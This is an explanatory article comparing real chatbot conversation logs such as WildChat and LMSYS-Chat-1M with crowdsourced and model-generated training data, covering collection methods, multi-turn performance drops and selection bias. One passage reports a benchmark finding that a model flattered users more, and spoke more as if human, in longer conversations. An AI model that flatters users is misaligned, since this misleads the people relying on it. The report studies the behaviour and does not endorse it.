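# Real user logs compared with synthetic and crowdsourced data for training chatbots and studying their users

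## What is an interaction log, and what are the alternatives?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that predicts text, with a chat window in front of it. Whoever runs the chatbot can save everything users type and everything it replies. An interaction log is the saved record of a conversation between a person and a deployed chatbot, which the person had for their own reasons and not to produce data for someone else. One user message and the chatbot's reply make a turn, and a conversation with two or more turns is a multi-turn conversation.

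Chatbot developers and researchers use logs to train models and to learn what users do. They also use them to build user simulators, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation so that a developer can test a chatbot without recruiting anyone. For all of these purposes, they can instead use requests and conversations written to order by recruited workers or volunteers (crowdsourced data) or generated by a language model (synthetic data). Neither alternative requires storing strangers' private messages.

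### From base model to chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned to predict what comes next from a very large amount of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes the result as knowledge without behaviour. The model has learned facts, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because on many web pages one question follows another.

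Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model by example. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good reply, and train the model to give a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of that reply, given the request and the reply's earlier tokens. The request serves only as context. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced an early open chatbot from a group of university researchers, reports that the team computed the training loss, the error that training reduces, only on the chatbot's output. Amazon researchers Chang, Cheng and colleagues did the same in *Rufus-Air* (2026). They excluded user messages, system messages and tool output from the loss, which left 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens. User messages therefore determine which replies the model practises, but the model does not learn to write such messages.

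Preference optimisation needs a different sort of record. *WildTrace* (2026) gives the standard form as a triplet: a request, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Developers can use comparisons like these to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, read the gap Δ between two replies' scores as a probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one:

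1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A gap of zero means a 50% probability, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then produces new replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation, a newer method, doesn't need a separate reward model. It directly raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

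Both steps train on conversations. Fine-tuning needs requests paired with good replies for the model to imitate, and preference optimisation needs requests with competing replies and a judgement of which is better. After the first exchange, both also need the earlier messages, because a request like "shorter, please" can't be answered properly without them.

The sequence goes back to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies seldom run it only once and instead keep renewing the preference data and reward models. Recipes have also grown longer. The one from Chang and colleagues has eight stages, several of which reward the model for something a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Preference training comes last and covers open-ended quality, which a program can't check. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip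 preference training entirely for reasoning and agent work. Conversations with users are therefore presumably most useful for training the behaviour that nobody can grade automatically, and less useful for improving a chatbot's mathematics.

### Conversations made to order

The cheapest way to get training examples is to have another language model write them. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and outputs written by people. They showed examples from this set to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it generate similar ones, which produced 52,000 instructions with outputs for under $500. Fine-tuning a small open model on these took three hours. When five of the authors compared the result blind with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Each example has only one instruction and one answer, and none of the instructions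 came from a user who needed the answer.

OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to build competitors, which limited how the Alpaca data could be used. The software company Databricks had trained the first version of its model, Dolly, on that data. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that people most often asked him whether they could use Dolly commercially, and they could not. So Databricks set up a contest among its 5,000 employees to write training data. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reported that the company asked them for question-and-answer dialogue, summaries, creative prose and anything else that might be useful.

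According to Databricks' description of the dataset, employees wrote pairs of prompts and responses in eight categories, seven from the InstructGPT paper (such as brainstorming and summarisation) and one free-form. They could not use generative AI or take information from any website except Wikipedia. This produced about 15,000 records, again with one request and one reply each. Halfway through, the company let employees answer each other's questions, but asked them to pick only those they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. Chatbot users, by contrast, often ask questions because they don't know the answer.

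OpenAssistant collected multi-turn conversations from more than 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that gave volunteers one task at a time: writing an opening prompt, replying as the assistant, replying as the prompter, labelling a message, or ranking alternative replies. The messages formed trees, and any path down from the opening prompt reads as a conversation, though not necessarily one that two people had, because the volunteer who wrote a follow-up may never have seen the thread before. The guidelines also told prompters to explore diverse and challenging inputs, an instruction real users don't receive. Points and leaderboards rewarded the work, and a small number of power users did a large part of it. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. People wrote about 95% of them, on both the user's side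 and the assistant's.

Paid workers produced the HH-RLHF dataset, where "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic hired them through MTurk, an online marketplace for piecework, and Upwork, one for freelance work. A worker typed a message to a model, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from that reply. In a second version of the task, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, so those conversations became more harmful by design. A typical conversation contains about four such choices.

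In HH-RLHF, the person who asked the question reads the answer and then writes the follow-up. But that person was doing a job and had to think of something to ask. The team found that roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues also discouraged repetition, which they suspected led experienced workers towards esoteric subjects.

### Conversations people had anyway

ShareGPT began as a browser extension, not a research collection. Two developers, Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston, released it in December 2022, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*. Users talked to ChatGPT as usual and could click a "share" button to turn a conversation into a public web page. The conversations are real, but users picked the ones they thought worth showing, and the extension's Chrome Web Store listing, *ShareGPT*, invites them to share their "wildest"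 ones with friends. LMSYS gathered about 70,000 of these conversations to train Vicuna and did not plan to release them, but copies of ShareGPT data circulate. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) uses one in its comparison of seven conversation datasets.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023, collected on a website where the Vicuna researchers let the public try their chatbot alongside others. Visitors could talk to one model, to two anonymous models drawn at random, or to two models they chose. They did not have to register or pay, and they gave consent by accepting the terms of use. The team regularly published a leaderboard of the models to keep people coming back. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes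 the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. They are still logs, since nobody commissioned the conversations, but curiosity about the models must have prompted many of them.

### Collecting WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) wanted data closer to everyday use for *WildChat*. They offered people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in exchange for their chat history, according to the project page of Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset. The team put two chatbots, one using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers publish working demonstrations of models. Collection ran from April 9, 2023 to the end of April 2024, but the researchers suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

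Users needed no account, but they had to agree twice before they could type anything. On the first screen, they agreed that the service might collect their messages, the replies, and technical details of their device and connection, for purposes that included research and product development. They also agreed that the team might publish the data or share it with third parties, and might keep it for as long as necessary. In a pop-up, they then consented separately to publication and sharing.

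The server stored individual turns rather than whole conversations. Each request included the conversation so far, so the team could rebuild conversations by finding turns whose histories fitted together. It also matched IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and request headers, which give the browser version and the languages the browser accepts. Because some people's IP addresses changed mid-conversation, the team relaxed the IP condition where necessary. This process turned 2,713,695 turns into 1,054,528 conversations. Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 for a benchmark called WildBench and published the rest. Suh and Chang list a later release, WildChat-4.8M, with newer models such as OpenAI's o1.

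Before publication, the researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web links from text in ten languages. They looked up the country and state for each IP address and then hashed it, replacing it with a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. The dataset does not group conversations by user, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers could do so with the hashed addresses and headers.

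### The four parts of a log

A log can have four parts: the user's request, the chatbot's reply, the user's follow-up message reacting to that reply, and metadata (times, places, identifiers). The metadata can link one user's conversations over weeks or months. Synthetic and crowdsourced substitutes imitate some of these parts much better than others.

| Dataset | Who wrote the request | Who wrote the reply | Follow-up | Link between one user's conversations |
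|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Language model | Language model | None | None |
| Dolly | Employee | Employee | None | None |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteer | Mostly volunteers | From any volunteer | None: volunteers did tasks |
| HH-RLHF | Paid worker | Language model | From the same worker | None: workers did assignments |
| ShareGPT | User | ChatGPT | From the same user | Only what users chose to share |
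| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Site visitor | One of 25 models | From the same visitor | No user identifier among the listed fields |
| WildChat | User | GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 | From the same user | Indirect, through hashed IP addresses and headers |

The chatbot's replies are the easiest part of a log to replace, because a model wrote them. Dolly and OpenAssistant, which are not logs, contain far more human-written replies than any of the real logs. Zheng and colleagues say that the prompts in their collection are valuable alone and that anyone can regenerate the answers with another model. Model-written replies are also common in current training data. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on 17 public datasets, several of which contained replies from models such as DeepSeek-R1.

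Requests are also easy to produce, but realistic ones are harder. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to tell which of seven datasets a conversation came from, with the chatbot's replies hidden. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It was best at identifying HH-RLHF, the only one of the seven in which workers wrote under instructions for pay, and caught 86% of those conversations. Paid workers therefore do seem to write differently from people who want something from the chatbot. But the classifier could also tell the two releases of WildChat apart 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so logs also differ from one another in ways that payment cannot explain.

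Follow-up messages are harder to imitate. Alpaca and Dolly have none, and those in OpenAssistant come from people playing a role. HH-RLHF comes closest, but a worker who asks for help with an invented problem cannot try the advice and come back annoyed. A language model can also write the user's next message, but how closely such messages resemble real ones has to be tested.

A developer can invent metadata that gives a user a long history, but that history can't be right or wrong because the user doesn't exist. Real logs often lack user histories too. For each conversation, Zheng and colleagues list an ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of a content filter, none of which identifies the user. WildChat's hashed IP addresses identify users only roughly, since an address can change and a household or office may share one.

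In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues argued that a small number of carefully chosen examples might be enough to turn a base model into a good chatbot. If so, most of WildChat's million conversations would be surplus. In response, Zhao and the other WildChat researchers granted that so much data might not always be necessary. They valued the data because it was real, and wrote that such interactions are "invaluable not only for training more robust chatbots" but also for "facilitating user modeling ...".

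That is three claims, and they depend on different parts of the log. Training needs only requests, plus follow-ups if a model can learn from users' reactions. User modelling, which means predicting or imitating what a user will say, needs follow-ups, and a profile of one particular person needs several of that person's conversations. A study of how people change their habits over months depends most on the metadata, and even WildChat has only a hashed address and a browser version for this purpose.

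## What do logs contain that written and generated conversations lack?

To show that real conversations were worth collecting, Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with five datasets that already existed. Their figures for turns, message length and languages are as follows:

| Dataset | Source of the requests | Mean turns per conversation | Mean tokens per user message | Languages | Turns in English |
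|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Language model | 1.00 | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| Dolly | Employees | 1.00 | 110 | 1 | 100% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 2.34 | 33 | 11 | 56% |
| ShareGPT | Users | 3.51 | 94 | 41 | 92% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Site visitors | 2.02 | 70 | 65 | 78% |
| WildChat | Users | 2.54 | 296 | 68 | 53% |

WildChat has the longest messages and the most languages, and ShareGPT has the most turns, but some of these differences are much less meaningful than they seem.

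### Turns, length and languages

Alpaca and Dolly contain only single-turn conversations in one language because their makers asked for nothing else, so OpenAssistant is a fairer comparison with real logs. Its volunteers wrote almost as many turns per conversation as WildChat's users, and nearly the same share of them in English. OpenAssistant also has more turns per conversation than LMSYS-Chat-1M, another real log, and a smaller share in English. Crowdsourcing can evidently match logs on these two measures if the organisers ask for several turns and recruit outside the English-speaking world.

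Generated data can also match logs in size and number of languages. *ReSURE* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning with unreliable conversations, lists M2Lingual, which has 182,000 generated conversations in 70 languages, two more languages than WildChat. It also lists UltraChat, a set of 1.5 million conversations in which ChatGPT imitated human interaction.

The language counts are unreliable because the method of counting can more than double the result. Zheng and colleagues counted 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 35 in OpenAssistant, while the WildChat team counted 65 and 11. WildChat's lead over LMSYS-Chat-1M, 68 languages to 65, is therefore weak evidence that it contains more languages.

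The average number of turns in WildChat doesn't describe a typical conversation, because 59% of conversations have a single turn and the other 41% must average about 4.8. The overall average fell to 1.61 turns in a later, larger release of WildChat, which *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared with its own published collection of conversations that people had shared from five commercial chatbots. In the same WildChat release, the average user message grew to 1,993 tokens, nearly seven times the earlier figure. The standard deviation is about 8,800 tokens, so a minority of very long messages must account for much of that average.

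Conversation length also varies by product. In ShareChat, conversations average 5.28 turns with ChatGPT and 1.41 with Perplexity, a search service, so no single number of turns is typical of real use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studies how users question chatbots' answers in ShareChat and WildChat, warns that any comparison between the two datasets also reflects differences in collection method, geography and model version.

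Message length is the clearest difference between logs and written or generated conversations. Messages average 70 to 296 tokens in the three logs, compared with 20 in Alpaca, 33 in OpenAssistant and, by Zheng and colleagues' count, 19 in HH-RLHF, whose writers were paid. Dolly is the exception, probably because tasks such as summarisation include the source passage. People with a real problem often have something to paste in, such as a broken program or a draft letter, which people inventing a request usually lack.

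Even so, a long message may not come from a person with a problem. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of LMSYS requests that followed the same template, and suspected that somebody had used a script to submit them in batches.

### The coverage test

Counts also don't show what the conversations are about. A million long messages in 68 languages could all be about the same subject. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested how well each dataset covers the others by training a language model on one and measuring how well it predicted the requests in another.

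They started with Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each dataset. They then gave each copy the opening requests from the other datasets and recorded the probability it had assigned to each token that actually came next. Averaging over all N tokens gives the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to this number, and lower values are better. An NLL of 2, for example, gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens.

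The copy trained on WildChat predicted the requests in OpenAssistant and ShareGPT better than any other copy except those trained on these two datasets. On Alpaca and Dolly it came close to the best score. The team ran the test on an earlier, incomplete version of WildChat.

A low score is evidence that WildChat contains requests like those that volunteers and ShareGPT users wrote, but the proportions could still be wrong, since a small share of a dataset's messages can be enough to cover a subject. Language must also account for some of the result, because fine-tuning only on Alpaca's English gives a model no training in the Russian or Spanish found in OpenAssistant.

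The test also does not show that WildChat makes a better chatbot, because it measures how well a model predicts requests rather than how well it writes replies. It used only opening requests, so it leaves out everything users wrote after seeing an answer.

### Vague requests, second errands and mixed languages

Zhao and colleagues also give examples of user behavior that would not show up in any count. Some users make vague requests, mix languages, or change the subject halfway through a conversation, and others try toxic requests or jailbreaks.

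Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked more closely at how later messages depend on earlier ones, using WildChat and ShareLM, a collection of chats that people contribute through a browser plugin. One WildChat user asks for references to support a text, then reports "The second one is not working", and then complains about another reference. These complaints can't be understood without the chatbot's list. Another user asks for a design for a home storage system and responds with numbered corrections, saying that the design should be less detailed, allow for far less than half a terabyte of new data a year, and use mostly existing hardware. The user presumably worked out some of these requirements only after seeing a design that didn't meet them.

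Many later messages in a conversation don't refine earlier requests. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify later messages and estimated that 36.4% of them can be answered without knowing the conversation so far. They also read 50 conversations and found three common patterns: a long opening text followed by questions about it, a series of loosely related requests, and a single piece of work that the user keeps correcting.

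A volunteer could write any of these, but one who is continuing a stranger's thread, as in OpenAssistant, has no second task of their own to bring up. Real users often bring up a second task without opening a new chat.

Mixing languages is also common among people who speak several. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who speak four languages chatted with a bot, once about university and once about culture. Of the 24 people who talked to a Llama model, 54% switched language at least once in the first conversation and 42% in the second. Of the 18 who talked to a GPT model, 28% switched in the first and 67% in the second. These samples are too small for the exact percentages to be reliable (28% of 18 is five people), but switching was clearly common. The participants were recruited, so crowdsourcing can also capture switching if the organisers find multilingual people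 and let them write as they please.

Generating text that mixes languages takes care, because scattering foreign words through English text would be a poor substitute for what bilingual people write. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) describes a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English while completing a map task with a human partner. People generally enjoyed this when the switching was predictable. When the bot switched at random or produced phrases like "la fork", which bilingual speakers don't use, they enjoyed the task less and did worse at it. The researchers had told the bot to switch in these ways, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model mixes languages without such instructions.

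### Why later turns matter

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot that answers complete questions well does not cope when the same question arrives in pieces.

They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, covering code, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries. They split each instruction into "shards". The first shard gives the overall aim, and each of the others adds one detail. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages.

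GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It chose which shard to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation. Each conversation ended when the chatbot gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. The team compared this with two single-message versions, the original instruction and a list of all the shards. They tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each version, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

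Performance fell by 39% on average between the original instruction and the sharded conversation, and every model got worse on every task. Models given the shards as a list scored 95.1% as well as they did with the original, so the rewording can explain only a small part of the loss. On arithmetic, GPT-4o scored 93.8 with the original, 91.9 with the list and 67.9 in conversation. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause a drop in the two models tested this way. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

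Laban and colleagues separate two possible causes. Aptitude is the score a model reaches in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between that score and the score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the problem in conversation, but their results varied much more from run to run.

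The snowball problem shows how this can happen. A model that has been told Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but not that eight melt each hour, can answer three hours when the right answer is five. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer before they have all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers when the missing details arrive. Huang and colleagues found the same behavior in real logs. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model kept a setting from the old code that broke the new code.

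Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models are as capable as before but misread what the user wants. When a request is vague, a model assumes what an average user would mean, and the simulated user never objects. They say larger models or better training alone can't fix this, because the conversation doesn't contain the missing information. They used a second model to rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction, guided by lessons from earlier failures, and this recovered much of the lost performance.

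This argument fits real users who never quite say what they want, but it fits the experiment less well, because the simulated user has revealed everything by the last message. Laban and colleagues also tried adding a final message that repeated all the details. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 on four of the tasks, still well below the 90.9 it scored when given the same details in a fresh chat. Misunderstanding can hardly be the whole problem if a full restatement doesn't solve it. The rewriting remedy can't settle the question because the model that answers sees only the new instruction and none of the earlier wrong answers.

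Newer models have improved only somewhat. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward in early 2026 and found an average loss of 33%, though some lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Handa and Azad's *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the experiment with ten models and questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy fell by 17% when the models answered from memory and by 11.7% when they could look up documents using everything the user had said so far.

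None of this required logs, and fixing the problem may not either. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a language model to split arithmetic problems into shards. They fine-tuned small models on the resulting conversations, in which the right response to an incomplete problem was to wait or ask for what was missing. In a second stage, they gave one copy of each model the whole problem at once and another copy the conversation, then trained the second copy to assign the same probabilities to the final answer as the first. In arithmetic conversations, the trained models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. This result is evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that training can't close the gap, at least when the user eventually supplies every detail.

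These experiments therefore make a strong case against relying on single-turn data such as Alpaca and Dolly, but a weaker case for using logs. Logs still have the advantage of including users who change their minds or start on something else, whereas the simulated user only reveals parts of a fixed instruction. Laban and colleagues say that their simulated conversations are not representative of real ones, and they expect performance to drop more in real conversations because real users are less orderly. Huang and colleagues' figures suggest a smaller drop for some messages, because a model has less to lose track of when a request stands alone. The 39% drop is therefore not a reliable estimate of the average drop for real users.

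Tests on real follow-up questions have weaknesses too. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored chatbots on patients' medical questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones, and every other model's score also fell. But the later questions may have been harder, and there are no single-message versions of them for comparison.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested 16 models for undesirable behaviour such as flattery by having them continue real conversations. The ranking largely matched the one from opening messages alone, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth on opening messages to 14th in longer conversations, largely because it flattered users more and talked more as if it were human. A developer who tested only opening messages would have missed this. However, the users' follow-up messages in the logs were responses to the recorded replies, not to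 the tested model's.

### Requests from native speakers

Translating English requests is a cheap way to get requests in many languages. Two studies from 2026 suggest that translation loses something, though neither compares logged requests with generated ones.

*RealityTest* (2026) studied how people ask a chatbot whether it is human, and used automatic translation to prepare short scenes for participants in several countries. An author fluent in French noticed that the translations no longer sounded like conversation, so the team changed its instructions to ask for what a native speaker would actually say instead of a word-for-word version. Even so, the wording was rated highly awkward in 18.9% of ratings for Chinese and 13.3% for Hindi, compared with 6.7–9.0% for English, French and Spanish. Better prompting can presumably help, but it helped some languages more than others.

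*CulturALL* (2026) examined translation in the other direction, testing a model on culture-specific tasks in the original 14 languages and then in English translation. Accuracy in English was 36.40%, which the paper reports as 8.08% lower than with the originals, even though models usually do better in English. *CulturALL* suggests that translation may lose cultural context. The tasks were benchmark questions rather than everyday requests, and a developer short of Hindi data would translate out of English, not into it. Still, if questions lose useful information when translated into English, questions originally written in English probably never contained it.

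Translating requests also doesn't change what they ask about, so a Russian dataset translated from English would reflect the interests of the people who wrote the English. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted WildChat's requests by purpose and found that searching for information predominated among Dutch, Portuguese and Russian speakers. Screenshots of chatbot use that people had posted on Twitter showed a different pattern, and the paper warns that WildChat has its own biases in each language.

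Even large logs contain few native requests in many languages. French makes up about 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, but 89% of the prompts on the French government's chatbot comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026).

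## Whose behaviour do the public logs record?

The amount of French in a log, like almost everything else about the log, depends on who runs the service and which users find it. The conversations in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT are real, but they are not a random sample of all chatbot use. Each collection method favoured some people and some conversations, which statisticians call selection bias.

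### How people ended up in each collection

The WildChat chatbots were open to anyone, but they were hosted on a site for developers, and Zhao and colleagues think most users probably came from the IT community. Links also circulated on several subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, so members of those forums may be over-represented. Users didn't have to register, which may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid under their own name. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, about twice the share in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

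About 22% of WildChat's users had IP addresses in the United States, 16% in Russia, 10% in China and 5% in Hong Kong. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, so people there had an extra reason to use WildChat's free service, which passed their messages to OpenAI's models.

The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from about 210,000 people, many of whom wanted to compare different models. A person testing a chatbot may ask a riddle whose answer they already know, or try to make it misbehave, and never ask for help.

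A conversation entered ShareGPT or ShareChat only if the user published it and somebody then found it. Yan and colleagues found ShareChat's links through the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Japanese makes up 18% of ShareChat, second only to English, and no other language reaches 3%. These shares are unlikely to reflect how the world uses chatbots.

The mix of products depends on where researchers search. *sharetrawl*, a 2026 collection that extends ShareChat, also searched code repositories, Reddit and other social sites. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, accounts for 33% of the conversations in *sharetrawl*, compared with 10% in ShareChat. The dataset's description includes a warning that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

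Yan and colleagues see an advantage in ShareChat's method, because users could wait until a conversation was over to decide whether to make it public. WildChat's users knew before they typed anything that researchers might publish it, and people who know they are being watched may behave differently. But ShareChat's users could also censor themselves by keeping a conversation private. The filter flagged only 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, less than half the WildChat rate. Anonymity must explain part of that gap, but there is no sign that the consent screens made WildChat's users especially cautious.

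### What they asked for

Zhao and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the English opening requests in 1,000 WildChat conversations by task. It put 61.9% under "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% under analysis and explanation, 6.7% under coding, 6.3% under factual information and 6.1% under mathematics. The team had warned that its technical audience might produce too many coding questions, so the coding share is surprisingly small.

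For comparison, Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reviews OpenAI's published ChatGPT data, which cover a million messages a month from adult users. In July 2024, three months after the last conversations in the first WildChat release, writing made up 34.1% of requests and practical guidance 26.1%. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up 13.5%.

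WildChat seems to have almost twice as much writing as ChatGPT did, but the difference may come from how requests were labelled. "Assisting" is a vague label, and the classifier may have applied it to requests that OpenAI counts as practical guidance. OpenAI's writing and guidance categories add up to 60.2%, close to WildChat's 61.9%. Coding and mathematics add up to 12.8% in WildChat, also close to OpenAI's figure. On this reading, the two mixes are similar, and the 61.9% is poor evidence of bias.

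ShareChat differs more clearly. Yan and colleagues classified about 10–11% of the messages in its ChatGPT conversations as writing, well below OpenAI's figure for any month that Rijo reports. Their classifier was about 82% accurate, so its errors probably don't explain the whole gap. The share is presumably low because people have little reason to publish conversations about things like cover letters or emails to a landlord.

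OpenAI's figures are an imperfect standard of comparison too. They exclude business accounts, people who opted out of training or deleted their accounts, and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI also counted every message, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted only the first in each conversation.

A topic's measured share can depend on how it is defined, even within the same set of conversations. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* (2026) covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a US panel shared with researchers. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of any subject. The share rose to 22% when a classifier counted any health content, including emotional support. It is therefore risky to compare health figures from different studies unless they used the same definition.

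### One set of labels for several sources

The AI Observatory, a 2026 project, combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets and applied a common set of labels to them. The conversations covered 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025. According to Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the project's leaders, Anka Reuel and Shayne Longpre, wanted a way to check companies' reports, which no independent source can corroborate. Use differed between models, even those from the same company, in ways that company reports tended not to show, and Longpre concluded that no single company's report gives a full account.

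Pooling seven datasets does not make the combined data representative, though. If one dataset contains mostly programmers, the overall share of programming depends on how many conversations the researchers take from it. The common labels are more useful for comparing the datasets.

Suh and Chang applied the Observatory's labels to three collections. A conversation could have several labels, so the percentages don't add up to 100:

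| Share of English conversations | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for new content | 77.4% | 57.3% | 79.5% |
| Asking for advice | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Role-play | 3.0% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Arts and entertainment | 62.1% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Technology | 45.3% | 46.5% | 66.1% |
| Adult or illicit content | 4.6% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| Follow-ups that extend the previous task | 30.2% | 22.4% | 60.5% |

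ShareGPT's users were twice as likely to build on an earlier task as WildChat's, which makes sense if people tend to share productive conversations. WildChat has far more about arts and entertainment than the other two, so it may well overrepresent creative writing. Suh and Chang's copy of WildChat had about 200,000 fewer conversations than Zhao and colleagues collected, probably because the toxic ones had been filtered out, as happened with the later WildChat-4.8M. The figure for adult content in WildChat is therefore probably too low.

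### Scripts and copied prompts

Some of the "users" were probably programs. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in WildChat-4.8M and traced them to large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for jobs such as translation and picking out the names in a text. A developer who needs 10,000 sentences translated can have a script send them to a free chatbot one at a time. Such messages serve a real purpose, but they reveal little about how people talk to chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of these templated prompts.

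They also removed addresses with improbably many conversations, or with conversations spanning more than three countries, states or languages, since several people probably shared them. These made up fewer than one in 500 addresses but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, or 21% of the dataset. An average over all conversations therefore gives a lot of weight to a few offices, schools or scripts. Even after this cleaning, a comparison with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot suggested that WildChat has too many experienced, heavy users.

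The collections differ in how much repetition they contain. Before their experiment, Suh and Chang removed duplicates, requests found in more than one dataset, and opening prompts containing a run of seven words that appeared more than 100 times in the same source. This removed 46% of the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 40% of those in WildChat, but only 7% in ShareGPT and 5% in ShareChat. The limit of 100 tends to remove a larger share of big datasets, because an ordinary phrase is more likely to reach it among a million conversations than among 80,000. Still, few people would bother to share the same templated request repeatedly, whereas a free service records every one.

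### Can a program recognise the source?

Suh and Chang tested whether the conversations that remain after removing duplicates and templates look much alike. They repeated an experiment from computer vision, in which researchers showed in 2011 that a program could often tell which dataset a photograph came from.

The study used seven datasets: both releases of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2025 collection of votes from the same model-comparison site (Arena), ShareChat, ShareGPT and HH-RLHF. It included only English conversations, with giveaways such as the name placeholders in LMSYS-Chat-1M deleted. Hiding the chatbot's replies as well left only the user's words and the number of turns. Each dataset supplied 40,000 conversations for training the classifier, 3,000 for choosing its settings and 7,000 for testing it. The classifier was a simple one that learned to predict the source by weighting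 the numbers an existing language model, Qwen2.5-7B, computes internally when it reads a conversation.

The classifier told the seven datasets apart with 53% accuracy, far above chance. To find out how, Suh and Chang used only WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, where accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was 68.8% with the opening message alone, but only 38.8% with just the number of turns and words. Putting everything in lower case made almost no difference. The classifier must therefore rely mostly on what people ask and how they word it.

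Perhaps the datasets simply cover different subjects. To test this, Suh and Chang chose equal-sized subsets from two datasets so that both had the same number of conversations about health, the same number asking for advice, and so on. They matched the purpose of the request, its topic, the types of follow-up, and finally the numbers of turns and words. Then they trained the classifier again on each pair, where guessing gives 50%:

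| Pair | Accuracy before matching | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
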